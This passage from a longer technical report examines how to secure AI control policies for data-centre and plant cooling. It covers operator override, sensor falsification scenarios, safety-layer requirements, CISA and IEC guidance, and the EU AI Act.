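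Bainbridge concluded that the response to failures that develop within seconds has to be automatic. She wrote that nobody should build the process if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By this standard, a person cannot be the last safeguard for coolant pumps that feed cold plates.

Later research supports parts of her argument. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a 2017 review, describes supervisors who lose track of what an automated system is doing and rely on it too heavily because it rarely fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect in simulated air traffic control, where an automated aid helped participants detect aircraft on conflicting paths but occasionally missed a conflict. Participants whose aid did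 less of the work resolved the missed conflicts faster than those whose aid did more. A policy that chooses and applies every setpoint is automation of the highest degree.

Process-control experiments resemble the operator's task more closely, but they don't reproduce the surprise of a real failure. In *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* (2017), seven graduate students controlled a simulated process by hand whenever one of its automatic subsystems failed. Each had trained for more than ten hours, and the researchers kept only those who performed consistently well. The study is evidence that people can learn manual control quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of how well an operator would perform if they had last used the controls a year ago and weren't expecting a failure.

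One driving-simulator study, *Under pressure*, included an attack. Nine drivers took back control of an automated car after an obvious ransomware failure, and six did so after a silent failure in which the turn signals stopped working. The difference was not statistically significant. After the silent failure, 32 drivers returned to their word puzzle, compared with 24 after the ransomware. Most drivers left the car in control in both cases, which may have been reasonable if it was still driving well. The drivers could also see the road, whereas a plant operator may have only a screen.

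None of these experiments measured operators taking over in a cooling or chemical plant, so they don't provide values for t_detect and t_decide there. A plant owner could measure both in unannounced drills, ideally at the end of a quiet shift.

### Modelling what the operator believes

An operator who fails to override usually has a reason that seems good at the time. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) extended STPA to look for such reasons. They demonstrated the method on the pilots' control of pitch during the stall of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

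Ordinary STPA uses the same controller diagram for software and people. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) shows the version for people, in which the process model becomes a set of beliefs about the present state of the process, how it behaves and its environment. The person updates these beliefs with new information, then works out what to do. Thomas (2018) adds that beliefs come from feedback "and other information", which for a plant operator would include training, gossip and phone calls.

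The analyst starts from an unsafe control action, asks which beliefs would make it seem right to the operator, and then asks how the operator came to hold them. For the cooling plant, the relevant beliefs concern the mode, the plant, the automation and outside conditions.

| What the operator believes | How the belief could be false | Unsafe action | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have switched the policy off" | The screen shows the request and not the actual source of commands | Waits for a recovery that never starts | The setpoint that the chiller reports |
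| "The supply water is at 45°F" | An attacker has lowered the thermometer's reading | Leaves the policy in control | A gauge on the pipe |
| "The policy picks strange setpoints, but they work" | It was true until an attacker caused one of them | Accepts a harmful setpoint | A reason for the setpoint that the operator can check |
| "Conventional control is always safer" | An attacker has altered the fallback controller | Switches to it at the first alarm | A recent test of the fallback |
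| "The servers are nearly idle tonight" | The load reading is false | Delays the override | The electricity meter |

*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the kind of mistake in the top row, in which a person misunderstands what the automation is doing. The hotel project's wrong status labels could have caused this mistake without an attacker.

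### False readings and strange setpoints

If the operator's display uses the falsified reading, the operator cannot detect the problem until another source contradicts the display. Servers are a natural second source because they usually have their own temperature sensors, separate from the building management system. But Davis and Bizo say that in an air-cooled data centre, the facilities team is responsible for the air as far as the racks and the IT team for everything inside them. The person who sees hot servers may therefore have no authority over the policy, and the time it takes one team to convince the other is part of the detection time.

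Sensors can also disagree when no one has tampered with them. In the experiment by Tradat and colleagues, the built-in sensor of one server model reached 32°C after 11 minutes, although the sensor at its air inlet never did. Processor temperatures were consistent with the inlet readings, and the researchers concluded that warm air was leaking back inside the server. An earlier test, *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis of Data Centers*, found a similar conflict, in which the external sensors indicated that enclosing the aisle gave the servers more time and the built-in sensors indicated the opposite. Staff who have seen many such disagreements may mistake one caused by an attacker for an ordinary one.

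A learned policy also makes timely overrides harder because it is useful partly for making choices that a person would not have made. An operator who questioned the 47°F chiller setpoint in the Trane trials would have been told that it was saving energy, and might not question the next unusual setpoint.

A policy that updates its setpoints every five minutes makes 288 updates a day. If one in a hundred looks odd, the operator sees about a thousand odd updates a year. Investigating each for 15 minutes would take roughly 45 minutes a day, and the operator would nearly always find nothing wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that a person can check such decisions in real time only if the computer makes them by a method, and at a pace, that the person can follow. She accepted that this might not be the most efficient method. The policy in the Trane trials was far from meeting her condition.

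### Provoked overrides

An attacker may also want the operator to take over. Leaving energy costs aside, an override helps only if the fallback is less likely to cause a loss than the policy is at that moment. Suppose one alarm in ten has meant that the policy was about to overheat the servers, and the fallback fails to keep them cool one time in a hundred. Overriding at every alarm then cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. But if an attacker has altered the fallback and triggers the alarm with a false reading, an operator who still overrides at every alarm replaces a policy that was working properly and, on a hot day, makes overheating almost certain.

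Even an intact fallback can control the plant less well than the policy does. The Trane team discarded the first two hours of data after each handover, which suggests that the plant took time to settle. At ENEOS Materials, the operator who takes over from the policy may be out of practice. An attacker could choose a day when the most experienced operator is on holiday.

Repeated false alarms alone may be enough to keep operators from overriding in time. Some operators would leave the policy off, which uses more energy but is otherwise harmless if the fallback is sound. Others would begin to ignore the alarm. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it. An attacker can deliberately create the same distrust before causing a real failure.

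One defence is to give operators an override that does little harm if the alarm was false. In the data hall, they could enter the full-load setpoint of 9°C by hand and start a spare chiller while someone checks the instruments. A false alarm would then leave the hall too cold for an hour. The override bypasses the fallback controller's rules, but it still depends on the command reaching the chillers unchanged.

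### What people can do that the rules can't

The case for human override is stronger than the laboratory evidence suggests, because people can act outside the control system. Dickens describes a New York data centre whose generators began to fail three days into the power cut after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The staff shut down part of the cooling to keep the servers running, and the temperature passed 100°F. They set up fans, opened windows and turned off some equipment, and within about four hours the air had stabilised between 95 and 100°F. They repaired the fault without any customer losing service.

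No safety layer described so far can open a window. Turning off equipment also changes the time condition, because it reduces the heat instead of restoring the cooling, and it works even if every chiller has stopped. The story is still a favourable case, because the staff had reduced the cooling themselves, so they needed no time to detect the problem, and they had hours to improvise. Accounts of successful improvisation also tend to spread more widely than accounts of failure.

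*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, calls the variability of human work an indispensable asset, without which few of the field's usual remedies would succeed. That variability also helps security, because an attacker can learn a written rule and plan around it, but will find it harder to predict that a technician will hear a pump change pitch or touch a pipe that the screen shows as cold.

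Such people need readings they can trust. Bainbridge passes on a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to their displays and to use software only for the details. A dial on the supply pipe is an inexpensive way to do this, and an attacker who changes the reading in the management system does not affect it. Walking to the basement to read the dial takes a few minutes. That is fast enough for a weakened cooling plant, which may leave ten minutes or more, but too slow for a cold plate, which leaves only seconds.

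Operators also need practice. Bainbridge proposed letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. A cooling plant could run without its policy for one day a month, with the operator choosing the setpoints for part of that day. At the savings measured in the Trane trials, this would raise the plant's energy use by about 0.3 to 0.4%. It would also give staff a regular chance to notice a damaged fallback controller.

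## Security requirements and official guidance

An owner needs a set of requirements because no single measure blocks all the loss scenarios. For example, a dial on the supply pipe does not protect the limits stored in the management system.

In STPA, the analyst turns each unsafe control action into a requirement by stating what the controller must do instead. In one earlier scenario, the safety layer replaced a safe setpoint with 52°F, although it accepted only 42 to 47°F from the policy. The matching requirement is that the layer must never send the chiller a value it would reject from the policy. An engineer can test this by sending a forbidden setpoint and reading what the chiller receives.

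### Seven requirements

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Falsified inputs | Altered safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety layer checks a measurement that the policy does not share | One false reading leads every controller to accept warm water | Yes, while the second measurement is sound | No |
| Each engineer signs in personally to change a limit, and a second person reviews the change | Someone loosens a limit or a replacement value unnoticed | No | Yes, if the review covers the rule in force |
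| Setpoints can move towards warmer water only slowly | One bad reading or command takes the plant straight to its limit | Partly, by giving staff time | Only if the speed limit is stored outside the layer |
| Every command expires unless a new one arrives | A mild morning's setpoint stays in force on a hot afternoon | No | No |
| The fallback controller runs on site | The plant loses its controller when an outside connection fails | No, unless it also avoids the false reading | No |
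| A separate system logs each veto and the setpoint the chiller reports | The layer stops rejecting commands, or logs a rejection that has no effect | No | Yes, by exposing the change |
| Staff regularly test the return to manual control | The override does nothing, or the fallback controller is damaged | No | Yes, for the override and the fallback |

The separate measurement has to cover the same quantity as the reading an attacker might falsify. When a false status signal showed the idle chiller as running, a power meter on that chiller would have shown that it was drawing no electricity, but a second thermometer would not have helped.

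A speed limit on control changes should apply only in the direction that increases risk. In the data hall, a load reading falsified from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the permitted setpoint from 9.4 to 11.8°C. If the setpoint can rise by at most 0.1°C every five minutes, that increase takes two hours. Lowering the setpoint should not be limited, because a slow return to 9°C would prolong the danger. The hotel's rule appears to apply in both directions, so a valve that takes 50 minutes to close would also take 50 minutes to open.

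Command expiry and a local fallback are worth having because an attacker or a broken cable can stop the policy's commands from arriving, but they don't protect against either of the two main kinds of interference. If the controller issues a command every five minutes, commands might expire after 15 minutes. A shorter period would switch the plant to the fallback whenever one or two messages were late.

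### The December 2025 guidance

The official document closest to this subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), published it on 3 December 2025. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, and the definition used in the document includes building management systems.

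Four recommendations apply directly to a learned policy. Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and set thresholds for returning to systems without AI. They should push data out of the plant network instead of giving an AI system standing access to the network. They should also have failsafe mechanisms that restore conventional automation or manual control.

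The document covers machine learning in general and mentions reinforcement learning only in passing. Both worked examples concern software that predicts when machines need maintenance, and in one the software can only read plant data. A policy that sends new setpoints every five minutes is a harder case.

**Human approval.** An operator would need nearly five hours a day to approve all 288 daily updates at one minute each, and Google's operators found a similar routine too laborious. For AI that updates control logic, CISA and ASD's ACSC offer a more workable option, in which a safety threshold, another sensor or a change of state triggers human involvement.

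In the data hall, the policy could choose any setpoint up to 10°C that the load rule permits, and need an operator's approval for anything warmer. The false load reading could then push the setpoint only 0.6°C over the true limit without approval, compared with 2.4°C before. Colder setpoints should not need approval, because the servers would keep warming while the policy waited for an answer. The operator would also need to see the electricity meter, because someone who saw only the false load would have no reason to reject 11.8°C.

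**Thresholds for switching back.** The guidance gives no numerical thresholds for reverting to conventional control, but the choice matters when the water warms by 0.1°C a minute. If the plant reverts after three consecutive readings over the limit, the third reading arrives 10 to 15 minutes after the water crosses the limit, when it is already 1 to 1.5°C too warm. A threshold that triggers before the water reaches the limit would avoid this but cause more false alarms, and neither approach works if the readings are false.

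A strictly one-way link out of the plant suits software that only makes predictions, but a control policy in the cloud has to send commands back. A program at the plant could collect new setpoints every five minutes, so that the cloud service had no standing access, but an attacker who altered the policy could still send bad setpoints. Running the policy on site removes the plant's dependence on outside commands. The plant could then send out data for training and accept new versions of the policy only after review. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to ask vendors whether their products can work on the premises or without a continuous cloud connection.

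**Failsafe mechanisms.** The four best-documented deployments already keep conventional control available, so they nominally meet this recommendation. That may not be enough, because in the false chiller status case the fallback controller relied on the same signal. The guidance suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses, but it does not require the fallback to have separate inputs.

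The agencies also warn that problems with active AI control can escalate before operators notice them, as they could with the cold plates described earlier.

### Zero trust and changes to limits

CISA wrote *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, and published it on 29 April 2026. Zero trust is a security approach that assumes an attacker may already be inside the network, so it checks each access request by identity, context and risk instead of trusting anyone who is already inside. The guide does not discuss AI, but several of its recommendations would protect a safety layer's limits.

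CISA wants every change to go through a formal management-of-change process, in which engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff review the proposal and a manager authorises it. It also wants a full backup immediately before and after the change. For changes to the logic of critical systems, its guide recommends multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. In many existing plants, that second proof is physical access to the equipment.

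Another recommendation is to set read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. The policy's account could then be allowed to write its setpoints but not the limits. This separation is weaker where the policy and the safety layer share a computer, as in the hotel.

CISA suggests checking backups with software that can compare a backup file with the running code. This comparison would also help expose an altered limit that checking only the stored file would miss.

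The guide also supports several rows of the table. It recommends that each part of the plant network be able to run its critical functions without outside networks, which a local fallback makes possible. It advises sending logs out of the plant without allowing control back in. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that AI decisions should be logged under a separate identity. An investigator could then tell whether the policy, the safety layer or a person chose 13°C.

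Identity checks are less effective against false readings. CISA notes that most operational networks use neither authentication nor encryption, so digital signatures would be a real improvement. A signature lets the recipient confirm which device sent a reading and that nobody changed it in transit, but not that the reading is accurate. If the thermometer has drifted, or an attacker changes the value before the device signs it, the safety layer receives a wrong value with a valid signature.

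### Functional safety and industrial security

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants and their safety instrumented systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which adopts the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, summarises IEC 61508's order of preference for safety measures. Designers should first make the equipment inherently safe, then add protective devices, and rely on information for users last. In a cooling plant, they would first provide a large store of cold water, then an automatic limit, and finally a warning on a screen.

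These standards rate many protective functions by how often they may fail when needed. At safety integrity level 2, for example, a function that acts only rarely must fail less than once in 100 demands. The overall risk also depends on how often demands occur. If the water would pass its limit without protection once every ten years, and the protection fails once in 100 times, a dangerous event occurs about once in 1,000 years. If a policy runs closer to the limit and causes one demand a year, a dangerous event occurs about once in 100 years with the same protection.

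An attacker invalidates this calculation by both causing the demand and disabling the protection. IEC 62443, the main series of industrial control security standards, therefore classifies protection by the attacker's skill and resources. It divides a plant into zones with controlled connections between them. A low failure rate under IEC 61508 does not show that a system can resist the attackers described in IEC 62443, so an owner needs both assessments. IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of safety instrumented systems since its 2016 edition.

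ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with AI more directly and sorts its uses into levels, two of which cover AI outside the safety function. At level C, the AI can still affect that function indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant needs it. At level D, separation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent any effect. A policy that pushes the water towards its limit belongs at level C, even if its vendor describes it as only an energy optimiser.

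In the report's example classification, AI at level C may learn only during development, while AI at level D may keep learning in use. The Trane team's daily retraining does not clearly fit level C because development in effect never ended, although each new version was checked before it ran the plant. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also warns about systems that explore at random while connected to a dangerous process. The Trane controller filtered its exploratory commands first, which reduces this concern to the extent that the filter's readings were correct.

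The report describes protecting the system with a conventional backup controller and a supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, that keeps the AI within safe limits. If the limits are too tight, the AI imitates the limiter and no longer provides a benefit. The report also cautions that human supervisors sometimes fail to reduce the risk enough and can add risks of their own. It considers how AI can remain safe under attack, but explicitly excludes how to control the malicious action itself.

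TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs designers without setting requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to set them. DIN, the German standards body, says on its page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, that this part will contain requirements, including for conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. That description fits the safety layers discussed here. The British body BSI says that Part 3 will include general considerations on how security threats affect safety. According to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 3 was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The draft can still change, so an owner should not yet write its clauses into a contract.

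### The EU AI Act

The agencies' guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act creates legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six such uses: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A large data centre may qualify. Ordinary office buildings and chemical plants are not on the list, although separate product rules may apply to a chemical plant's equipment.

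It is less clear whether a cooling policy is a safety component. The definition given on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers a component that performs a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. Draft guidelines from the European Commission count an AI fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but exclude AI meant to improve service quality and operations. Cooling control has features of both, since the same setpoints save energy and keep the servers from overheating.

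An owner could argue that the policy only optimises energy use, because a separate conventional layer keeps the temperature safe. That argument would be weaker for a design like the one in the Trane trials, where learned networks also predicted whether a command would break a limit. It would be weaker still if the safety layer shared the policy's sensors. According to the Commission's page on the draft guidelines, their examples are not exhaustive and may change. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its commentary *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, expects the Act's exceptions for minor supporting roles to be of little use to systems that directly protect infrastructure.

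These duties do not apply yet. Mondaq reports that the deadline for critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The change was part of the package that became the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of the European Parliament and Council of the EU dated 8 July 2026.

The package also narrows what counts as a safety component. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that AI functions in products will not automatically be high-risk if they only assist users or optimise performance and their failure creates no health or safety risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the date the new provisions apply. These provisions seem more relevant to a chiller sold with a built-in learned controller than to a policy that runs a whole data centre.

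### When security delays a safety fix

Reviewing every change to the water temperature limit stops an attacker from loosening it, but also delays an engineer who needs to tighten it. Suppose several fans in the data hall break down, and the remaining ones need colder water to keep the servers cool. An engineer wants to replace the load rule with a fixed limit of 9°C until the fans are repaired. If the review takes three days, the old rule will still permit 11.8°C at a load of 0.3 during that time.

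CISA acknowledges that management of change is almost always slower than updating office computers, and asks for escalation rules for urgent security fixes. Urgent safety fixes need a similar route. The owner could approve in advance any edit that lowers the limit, down to 9°C, and review each edit afterwards. Edits that raise the limit would still have to wait for approval. An attacker who misused the fast route could waste energy but could not use it to overheat the servers. In a plant where colder water might freeze a coil, the lowest pre-approved limit would have to be well above freezing.

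Emergency access creates a similar conflict. CISA calls it "non-negotiable", because strict access controls must not endanger safety, and suggests emergency accounts that expire quickly and leave a detailed record. Such an account can also be used to bypass every other control. In the data hall, it needs permission only to switch the policy off, start the chillers and set 9°C, not to loosen limits.

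CISA considers signing messages generally safer than fully encrypting them, because an expired certificate will not halt operations if messages remain readable. That is true only if the chiller still obeys messages that fail the signature check, and then it would also obey forged ones. The owner has to decide whether halted operations or forged commands are worse. For the data hall, the chiller could accept an unsigned command to go to 9°C, while raising an alarm, but refuse an unsigned command to go warmer.

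The right response to a confirmed attack also differs between plants. CISA notes that if an attacker has compromised a safety network, shutting down operations can limit the harm to financial loss. This may mean stopping the reaction in a chemical plant, but in a data hall it would mean shutting down the servers while the chillers keep running. An incident plan should state this clearly, because a technician told only to "shut down the plant" might stop the chillers first.

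The Bureau of Indian Standards text says that the properties that make a system resistant to attack can contradict those that make it functionally safe, and it leaves such conflicts to a higher-level assessment of the whole system. Separate safety and security teams could each meet their own standard and still leave the engineer in the fan example waiting three days.

### Expert agreement and measured effect

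The guides share many of these recommendations, including separation, reviewed changes and a way back to conventional control. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT*, a security vendor's blog post, describes "a maturing consensus" and cites a 2024 document that connects IEC 62443 with zero trust. This agreement is good evidence that experienced people consider the measures sensible and workable, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks the measures would stop.

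The documents that agree also share some sources. CISA and the FBI helped write both guides, and the April guide was deliberately aligned with existing standards. Security vendors, including Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the December guidance. They bring useful experience but also have a commercial interest in some of its recommendations, such as monitoring.

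Neither guide reports a trial of its recommendations. For example, CISA calls detection based on a plant's normal behaviour "highly effective" without giving a detection rate. The omission matters because the building detector described earlier caught fewer than half of the sensor attacks in its own study. The studies that measure individual safeguards, such as the separate supervisor chip and the secure filter on a drone, tested them on small laboratory systems.

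An owner can measure some of these effects directly by testing changes that cause too much cooling rather than too little. For example, a manager could authorise a secret change to the load rule from 13 − 4 × load to 13 − 5 × load. At a load of 0.9, the limit would fall from 9.4 to 8.5°C, which uses some extra energy but does not endanger the servers. The owner could then count the days until someone noticed, to estimate how long a harmful change of the same size might go undetected.
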